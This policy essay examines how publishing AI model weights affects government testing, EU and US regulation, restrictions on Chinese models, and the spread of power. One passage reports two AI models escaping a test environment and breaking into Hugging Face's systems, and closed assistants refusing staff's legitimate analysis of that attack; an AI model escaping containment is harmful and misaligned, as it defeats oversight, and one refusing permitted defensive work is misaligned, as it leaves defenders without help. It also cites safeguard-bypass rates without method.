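Nearly all of these tests send the model text and score its answers or actions. This can be done through an API, as CAISI did for the closed American models. Having the weights mainly let CAISI test Chinese models independently, without asking the developers or sending them its private questions, and choose the settings itself. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly.

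In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They still learned a good deal about its abilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

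CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its safety training removed, which is the test that most clearly requires a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can remove that training, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tested the abilities of some closed models using non-public versions with the provider's filters switched off. So cooperation from a closed developer can give a government some of the access that published weights provide.

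#### Criticism of the method and motive

CAISI is not neutral in the competition between American and Chinese companies. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among CAISI's duties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself was more careful, calling the results preliminary and acknowledging known limitations in its measurement methods, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

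In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the closed American models had their providers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any added filter. The results are a fair comparison of what a user gets from each model, but a poor comparison of how well the developers trained their models to refuse. They also don't describe Z.AI's own hosted service, and CAISI warns that tests through an API might give different results.

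CAISI's later reports include findings favorable to Chinese models, which a campaign against those models would have left out. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open models. A European agency or a Chinese university could check CAISI's results by repeating the public tests, though not private ones such as PortBench.

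The reports have influenced the policy debate. A Just Security article counts five since January 2025 and uses them to support "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". Closed competitors also cite them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 alongside their own tests for Anthropic, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a rival product, but it also reports that the model can help defenders. Evidence from open models can thus lead a government to restrict them. This is consistent with the claim that openness informs regulators, though few advocates of openness would welcome the restrictions.

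### Staff and computing power

A right to test a model is of little use to an agency that can't afford the tests. Computing costs vary widely by test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts one long run of its simulated network attack at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The institute averaged ten runs per model. The study of memorised books used 394 days of processor time, which is expensive for a small university group but manageable for a national government.

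Skilled staff are probably harder to find than processors. They have to design the tests, get the best performance out of the model and recognise when a faulty set-up has caused a poor score. UK AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them. Burnat and Davidson cite research that found the EU's AI Office lacked the resources to handle the amount of evidence the AI Act requires it to.

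Open weights can ease this shortage, since a regulator can use tests that universities and companies have already run. But those outsiders choose what to test, and their choices may not cover what the regulator needs to know. An agency also needs enough expertise of its own to tell a good study from a bad one.

### Losing sight of use

Publishing weights also reduces the information available about how a model is used. A company that runs a closed model can count its users, notice when an account asks for help with malware, and keep records that investigators may later obtain. The developer of an open model has no such records when people run it on their own machines. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source in such cases. It also can't ensure that the model's output is labelled as AI-generated, because users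 can remove the labelling.

In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. It grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". A regulator that learns of a dangerous fault in one of these models may be unable to find out which hospitals or power companies depend on it.

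Download counts are a weak measure of how widely a model is used. CAISI judged from them that few people had adopted Kimi K2 Thinking, which after a month had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age. But one downloaded copy may serve a million customers or sit unused, and the count misses copies that people pass on directly.

The loss is smaller than it first appears. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, developers of closed models see what customers send to the model but often not how the answers are used. Many people also use open models through hosting companies, which may keep logs. A regulator could ask those companies for information, though it would have to approach many of them instead of one developer. Some users choose open models because no provider sees their data, so any rule that restored full visibility would remove that benefit.

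### Do open developers disclose more?

Developers that publish weights might still be more open about other things, which would give regulators more than the weights alone. One way to check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use.

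In the first edition, from October 2023, three of the top four developers published their weights. Meta scored 54 for Llama 2, Hugging Face 53 for BLOOMZ and Stability AI 47 for Stable Diffusion 2. OpenAI came third with 48 for GPT-4. The average score was 37.

By the December 2025 edition, some of the most widely used open models came from developers that disclosed less than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all below the average of about 40 and below OpenAI (35), Google (41) and Anthropic (46). The index had changed its questions since the earlier edition, so a developer's scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, but its position relative to others in the same year is still informative. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95, which shows that a developer can publish its weights and also disclose nearly everything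 else the index asks for, and that the low-scoring open developers chose not to.

Published weights can only partly help to check what DeepSeek disclosed about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add text written by OpenAI's models, though some of the web pages contained such text. An auditor could test the weights for particular e-books, but finding one would not reveal whether DeepSeek had a licence for it. No known test of the weights could establish whether OpenAI's text was included deliberately or by accident.

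## Should the law ask less of developers who publish their weights?

When a regulator can't learn what it needs by testing the weights, it has to rely on the developer's records. The EU's AI Act excuses some developers of open models from keeping some of these records. The United States has set up voluntary government tests of new models before release, but reportedly doesn't ask American developers of open models to take part. The American concession is riskier, because a regulator may be able to get missing records later, but testing a dangerous model after its release can't undo the release.

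### The case for asking less

The European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the EU's exemption in its July guidelines. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and the Act treats a model as highly transparent if its developer publishes the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use it. The public can then check some of what a closed developer would have to report.

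Another argument for lighter requirements is that documenting a model takes about the same work whether the developer earns billions from it or gives it away, so the burden is heaviest for small teams.

The main objection is that the weights don't contain most of the information the law excuses the developer from disclosing, such as which safety tests it ran and how it chose the training data.

The cost argument also fits the exemption poorly, because the exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's size. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, releases most of its Qwen models under permissive licences and could claim the exemption for the smaller ones, while a five-person start-up that sells access to a closed model could not. If cost is the concern, the law should exempt small developers whether or not they publish their weights.

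### What the EU waives and what it keeps

The Act's duties fall on "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, lists the main duties and the exemption for open models. A separate article requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and exempts the same open models.

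| Duty | Open model that qualifies | What publishing the model supplies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | The weights and architecture, but no account of training or test results |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Waived | Information on use, abilities and limits, but not on the origin of the data |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Waived | Nothing |
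| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Kept | – |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Kept | – |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Kept | – |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the training process, the data used for training and testing, the computing power and the energy consumption. Publishing the weights provides little of this information. The third waiver is the hardest to justify as a reward for transparency, because published weights don't give a regulator anyone to contact. This waiver also helps foreign developers, including the Chinese companies behind many of the most popular open models.

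An exempt developer must still cooperate with the authorities, so the Commission can ask how it tested a model. But the developer had no duty to document its testing at the time, and an account written two years later is weaker evidence than a record made during training.

The Act partly accommodates the objection. Recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, states that open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set", so open developers must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the Act still misses a chance to demand transparent datasets in return for lighter regulation. This criticism is fair if the aim is an audit like the one that found abuse images in LAION-5B, for which a summary would have been useless. But it understates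 what the Act requires, because developers of both open and closed models must make the summary public.

A better exemption would excuse developers only from submitting information they have already published. If a developer has published its model's architecture and instructions for use, sending the same material to regulators in Brussels achieves little. The developer would still have to submit its test results and data records, but a competent developer will have most of them already.

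### Which licences qualify

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that "free and open-source" could be read too strictly or too loosely. Requiring developers to publish their training data would exclude most well-known open models, while counting any downloadable model might let capable, risky models escape scrutiny.

Two months later, the Commission's guidelines set a strict test for the licence but did not require developers to publish the data. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It can require users to credit the developer or to share altered versions on the same terms. It fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licence fails on the last point.

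The developer also can't charge for the model indirectly. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to make the model work, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website and users must pay or watch advertisements there. It can sell optional extras, such as a premium version, as long as the free model remains fully usable.

These rules favour licences that do little to prevent misuse. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models they examined had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Such licences grant such broad rights that a separate policy against harmful uses may have no legal force. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included a use policy. Some of these could qualify under the guidelines, which allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

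In practice, the loss of protection is probably small. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A developer can rarely enforce such a term against someone who runs the model in private.

### Where the exemption ends

An open licence does not exempt a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

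A common rule of thumb shows which models this covers:

*training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Training the version with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than the computing used to train it suggests, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Besides the ordinary documentation, the provider must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

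The exemption ends here because most of these duties concern the developer's conduct, and publishing the weights does not test the model or reduce its risks. Some of the duties fit open models awkwardly. Protecting weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

Much therefore depends on the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it because it reflected the technology of 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10^25 in July. If the threshold is too low, ordinary open models will face the full duties. But a dangerous model that was trained efficiently can also fall below a fixed threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it.

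The rules also do little about altered copies. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the original training computation. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^18, or 50,000 times less. A user can strip out a model's safety training with far less data than that, so people who publish versions without safeguards will almost never count as providers. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test. It wanted to avoid burdening the many people who adapt models harmlessly, but the amount of computation used is a poor guide to whether a change makes a model more dangerous.

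### The Commission's own tests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Article 92* also allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the provider has supplied insufficient information or to investigate a model with systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. Any request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

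*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, makes this power unusually broad. The European Commission can demand a closed model's weights, its source code, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't see what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint outside experts, after examining any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous year. These terms address several complaints about audits that laboratories arrange for themselves.

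Published weights still make the AI Office's work easier. It can download an open model and start testing without making a formal request, consulting the board or telling the provider. This holds even if the provider is abroad and ignores the Office's letters, which matters because some foreign open developers have no EU representative.

This advantage shrinks once the Commission can obtain a closed model's weights by order. In either case, it can't download the history of how the developer built and tested the model. The law requires a written record of that history for closed models and those with systemic risk, but not for exempt open models. The Commission may therefore have the poorest records about the models it can access most easily.

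Publishing weights also weakens one of the Commission's remedies. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before a full investigation is complete. A closed provider can comply by shutting down its service in Europe, but an open developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

#### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cooley describes its main changes as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices and simplifications. The official text shows no change to the open-source exemption, the systemic-risk threshold or the power to evaluate models.

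One amendment affects open models indirectly. It gives the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, according to a summary from the European Parliament. This usually covers chatbots from developers that keep their weights private. Most products that use open models come from unrelated companies, so national authorities will continue to supervise them. If a fault in an open model affects products in several countries, the authorities there may have to share what they find.

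### The American approach

American policy began with the question of whether to restrict open weights at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on the subject. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions then, or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. Nobel and colleagues consider the report the most thorough policy document on AI openness, but object that it dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights and neglected other components, such as training data.

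President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own, asking companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). In early August the administration completed a framework for testing them. The framework is voluntary and concerns the models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

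The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Outsiders know about its scope mainly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Because the wording is general, companies and officials could disagree about which models qualify. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported a similar account from three people in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

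The exemption changes nothing for most open models, because a model without state-of-the-art hacking abilities would fall outside the framework anyway. It matters only when an American open model reaches that level, which is when a test before release would be most useful.

Suppose two American companies each train a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without help. The first company keeps its weights closed and lets the government test the model before release. The testers find the ability, and the company delays the release or limits access to vetted customers. The second company publishes its weights on Monday. Government testers find the same ability on Friday, when thousands of people already have copies. The government can warn the owners of vulnerable networks, but it can't withdraw the model.

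The review is voluntary for closed developers too, so the exemption removes an expectation more than a legal duty. That expectation may still matter, since industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Open developers can still volunteer, and the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release, which shows that governments can test a model before its weights are published. But the exemption makes it easier for a developer in a hurry to skip the review.

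### Why defenders want open models left alone

Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), an essay published a few days after the framework's scope became known, similarly argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries. It adds that a market with only a few closed providers would give those companies too much influence over regulators.

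The essay's best evidence is a security incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack. Both refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The staff then turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, which helped them work out what had happened.

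This is a good reason to want capable open models, but a weaker reason to exempt them from tests, since a government could have tested GLM-5.2 before its release and still let Z.AI publish it. Closed providers could also have given verified defenders a version with fewer refusals.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) is an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers by a former head of public policy at Stability AI. Brooks thinks the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. People other than the developers can act on many of the risks. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

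Brooks also argues that rules which look neutral burden open developers more. A closed developer can monitor accounts and suspend customers to meet a duty to prevent misuse. An open developer has no accounts to suspend, so if the law makes it liable for what others do with its model, its only safe choice may be not to publish. Laws that exempt models below a training computation threshold create what Brooks calls a cliff, because an open developer whose model crosses the threshold suddenly faces obligations it has no clear way to meet.

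This is a strong objection to liability for downstream misuse, but a much weaker one to testing before release, when an open developer still controls the weights as fully as a closed one does. Brooks accepts this point and would, if necessary, require developers of leading models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a government institute and document their reasons for releasing. Although he advocates openness by default, he would therefore accept more testing of American open models than the administration reportedly asks for.

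In August 2025, Brooks opposed stricter rules partly because he judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within a year, Kimi K3 was completing more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, so his judgement needs fresh evidence.

### Restricting Chinese open models

Some American policymakers want to restrict Chinese open models but not American ones. The Brookings essay opposes a ban, comparing it to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation in the United States, while Chinese carmakers won customers elsewhere. The essay argues that people abroad would still choose the best model available, so the United States should build better ones.

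CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek are a sound reason to keep DeepSeek's agents away from sensitive systems, so the essay is too dismissive when it says that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. But the results do little to justify a general ban, since GLM-5.2 did much better.

A ban would also be hard to define and enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) ask what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement one. The developers are in China, so the obvious targets are the websites that host the files, the cloud companies that run them and the businesses that use them. Brooks notes that some proposals in Congress would have made it a crime to upload or even download certain open models.

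A further difficulty is altered versions, such as Perplexity's uncensored DeepSeek-R1 and the Nvidia version of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face. A ban that covered them would stop American companies from repairing and using Chinese models, but if it exempted them, anyone could avoid it by making a small change and publishing the model under another name.

A government can more easily control which models its own agencies and contractors run. A rule limited to them would protect sensitive systems and leave researchers free to test Chinese models. A general ban would end legal access for many of those researchers, while Chinese developers and foreign attackers would keep their copies.

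### Between exemption and equal treatment

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a middle course in which stricter tests apply to more capable models. Government institutes and outside specialists would set thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with chemical weapons, and decide how to test for them. Developers would test each new model before publishing it. Most models would pass and be released openly, as they are now.

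A model that exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way, giving sensitive records to approved users who agree to protect them. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without copying the weights. If safeguards improved, the model could later be opened more widely.

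De Gregorio would regulate particular abilities instead of whole models. A developer might publish a model's core weights but require identity checks for access to the components that give it strong hacking skills. This would preserve more openness if it worked, but De Gregorio concedes it is technically difficult. A model's skill at finding security flaws overlaps heavily with its skill at writing ordinary software, and a user could try to restore a missing ability by fine-tuning.

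| Approach | Before an open model's release | If the model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, as reported | No government test expected | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act | Safety tests only for models with systemic risk | The Commission can order it off the market |
| Brooks | Outside test for leading models, if necessary | The developer decides and records why |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Tests that tighten with capability | Verified researchers only, or no release |
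| De Gregorio | Tests of particular abilities | Restrict those abilities |

Brooks and *Beyond the Binary* both favour testing leading models, and differ mainly over what to do when the results are uncertain. Brooks wants strong evidence of serious harm before anyone restricts a model, because restrictions are sure to have drawbacks and the predicted harms may never happen. *Beyond the Binary* says the developer should have to show that release is safe, because proof of harm might come only after the harm has occurred.

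*Beyond the Binary* has the stronger case on this point, at least for a short delay, because a developer can still publish after waiting three months but can't take back weights it has already published. But a short delay can become permanent if each test raises new questions, or if the officials who set the thresholds face blame for harmful releases but not for holding back useful models. A fixed deadline for the government's tests, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

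*Beyond the Binary* finds no common standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model, and notes that one company may withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes a similar one. It also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

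## How could published weights spread power?

A developer that keeps its weights private decides how the model behaves, sets the price, can cut off any customer and chooses what to build next. Someone with sole control of a powerful enough model might also use it to seize or keep political power. Publishing weights affects each of these kinds of power through a different mechanism, so evidence that it spreads one kind is little evidence that it spreads the others.

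### Deciding how a model behaves

Every chatbot has a policy on which subjects it will discuss, which views it treats as respectable and when it refuses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's developer sets this policy alone, even though people increasingly use such models to get information and communicate, much as they use social media.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its policy on what the model may say becomes a default that others can change. Somebody who dislikes the policy can retrain the model and share the altered version, and other people can choose between the two. Perplexity did this when it removed political censorship from DeepSeek-R1. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulate human behaviour. Their simulations have to include toxic speech, because real people produce it, but most closed models would suppress it.

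Retraining takes skill and money, so most users will keep the model as released. Those who change it are often companies making decisions about other people. A bank that adapts an open model to rate loan applicants gains a choice that used to belong to the developer, but the applicants have no more influence than before.

Loan applicants may benefit from an open model if banks adapt it in different ways. When every bank relies on the same closed model, an applicant it misjudges may be refused everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models reduce this danger because they are easier to customise, so products built on them may behave less alike. The benefit depends on companies customising the models, since products built on the same unaltered model still share its mistakes.

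### Setting prices and terms

Suppose a company wants an AI model to check a contract. The job is worth $10 if the best closed model does it, and $8 if an open model does it slightly worse. Running the open model costs $1, so the company would gain $7 by using it. To win the job, the closed model's developer must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge no more than $3. With no open model or other competitor, it could charge almost $10.

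The general rule is:

*highest price = (value with the closed model − value with the open model) + cost of running the open model*

The rule applies as long as the open model is worth more than it costs to run. The table shows how the price changes with the open model's quality or running cost.

| Value with the open model | Cost of running it | Buyer's gain from using it | Closed firm's highest price |
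|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | $1 | $8.50 | $1.50 |
| $8 | $1 | $7 | $3 |
| $8 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $1 | $3 | $7 |

The wider the quality gap between an open model and a closed one, the less the open model holds down the closed one's price. The effect is therefore likely to be strong for routine work, such as sorting email, which both models do about equally well. For difficult research that only the closed model can do, the firm selling it can charge nearly as much as if no open model existed.

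A believable threat to switch is enough for this to happen, so the closed firm may keep all its customers and still earn much less from them. The threat also depends on what the open model costs to run. Anyone may host the same weights, so competition between hosting companies should keep their margins low, but it can do little to lower the price of the processors they all need.

Terms that customers dislike have the same effect as a higher price. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps data from customers of its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and concedes that the policy has real costs with customers. If the company in the example can run the open model on its own machines and would pay $2 to avoid storing its contracts with an outsider, the highest price the closed firm can charge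 falls from $3 to $1.

Published weights can also protect businesses from a supplier that competes with them. A closed developer that rents its model to makers of legal assistants might also sell its own, then charge those companies more or keep its best model for itself. A rival with its own copy of an open model is safe from that. It also avoids the cost of training a model from scratch, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated at about $6 million for the Llama 2 models at the rental prices of early 2024.

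### Cutting off access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its other models kept working. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

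Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the software flaws found using this bypass were minor and could also be found by other public models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

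One letter could have this effect because every customer reached the models through systems Anthropic controlled. If Fable 5 had been an open model, the government could have told American hosting companies to stop offering it, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could have kept running it. A foreign hospital that had built its record-keeping around the model would not have lost it overnight.

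Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. If Fable 5's weights had been published, even an excellent process couldn't have recalled them, however serious the danger.

Users of open models who rent computing power remain exposed, since the company that owns the machines can close their accounts.

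#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a longer dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts because its products could expose it to threats such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction.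 The requirement suggests that the department found it hard to stop using the model at once.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case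 Next?*

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the military feared that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over lawful uses and might have built in restrictions that officials didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter the military's tools without permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If so, the military was already safe from sudden changes to the software, and downloading the weights would mainly have freed it from Anthropic's two limits.

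An open model would have offered that freedom. The Pentagon could have run it on its own machines and retrained it to stop refusing, and under a permissive licence there would have been no limits on use to negotiate. The Pentagon could also have searched the model for hidden restrictions, although auditors with the weights don't always find them. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit a government that wants control of its own AI, because no change in a vendor's policy can take them away. But this argument only requires the government to hold the weights, and a vendor could deliver a private copy under contract without publishing anything.

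A government that holds a model's weights no longer risks losing access to the model, but the vendor can also no longer restrain how the government uses it. People who fear mass surveillance may see that as a loss, because a vendor could otherwise refuse to take part. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, sides with the government, arguing that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

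Thayer has a point, because nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a company's veto over an army is also a concentration of power. But "lawful" includes anything legislators have not yet forbidden, and AI may make some kinds of surveillance practical that once required too many people. Until legislators ban them, a vendor's refusal may be the only restraint, though it is a poor substitute for a law.

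The quality gap between closed and open models affects both what closed developers can charge and how long they can restrict government use. A government will accept a vendor's limits only if the closed model's advantage over unrestricted alternatives outweighs the drawbacks of those limits. As open models catch up, closed developers lose some of their power to overcharge and to refuse government requests.

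### Choosing what to build next

Open software has spread this kind of power before. Seger and colleagues cite Linux, whose freely available core underlies several operating systems that compete with Windows and macOS. Published weights likewise let outsiders study a strong model, learn how to improve it and modify it in ways its developer would not have funded. For instance, they can adapt it to a neglected language without persuading the developer that the language matters.

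People who build on published weights still start from a model that somebody else designed. The developer has already chosen the training data, and so has influenced which languages and subjects the model handles well. Seger and colleagues quote a paper by Widder and colleagues that calls such choices "editorial". Only the few organisations that can build a leading model can make them.

Developers of closed models also know more about what to improve. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these companies can learn from their users' conversations and feedback, which developers of open models generally don't see. Customisation splits the users of an open model among many versions, so an improvement to one may not reach the rest. Merging several models into one might partly solve this problem.

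The original developer also keeps control over whether to publish a successor. A company that has built its products around a series of open models can use the old ones indefinitely, but it can't make the developer release the next one. If the developer stops publishing weights, the company must find another supplier or fall behind.

The outsiders who gain influence are also a fairly narrow group, so giving more power to programmers is different from giving it to the public. Seger and colleagues describe the wider AI community, including its open-source part, as relatively uniform in wealth, culture, gender and location, though they say open-source groups are often more inclusive than technology companies. The research group EleutherAI and the BigScience collective, for example, have teams on at least four continents.

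### Using AI and having a say over it

Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean by "democratising AI". The table shows how far open release helps with each and what else they think each would require.

| What more people would share in | What open release contributes | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | Outsiders can study and change the model | Education, technical support and access to computing |
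| Using AI | People can adapt the model to their own needs | Interfaces that need no technical skill |
| Profiting from AI | Users pay the developer less, and rivals can build competing products | Taxes, or promises by developers to give away exceptional profits |
| Governing AI | Little, except for people who help build models | Public deliberation, democratic boards and regulation |

Publishing a model can let more people use AI without giving them a say in how it is governed. If a company publishes a model that imitates voices, everyone in a town may be able to use it. But they had no say in the decision to publish it, even though any of them may later get a call from a fraudster who sounds like a relative. Seger and colleagues point out that deciding to publish a model is itself an exercise of power, usually by a private company.

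People can also benefit from a model they can't use. Seger and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers medicines but could also discover poisons. A small group could run it under tight control while everyone who needs the medicines receives them.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. Under open access, anyone may take from a resource and no rules limit them. In a governed commons, a defined community makes the rules, and most people affected by them can help change them. A typical open model is closer to open access, because anyone may copy it but users have no vote on what the developer trains, documents or releases next.

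Copying a model doesn't use it up the way overgrazing uses up a pasture, so a lack of shared rules won't exhaust it. But somebody has to host the files, keep the documentation accurate and pay for improvements. Garrido-Merchán argues that the limited labour and infrastructure for this work are what give a community something to govern.

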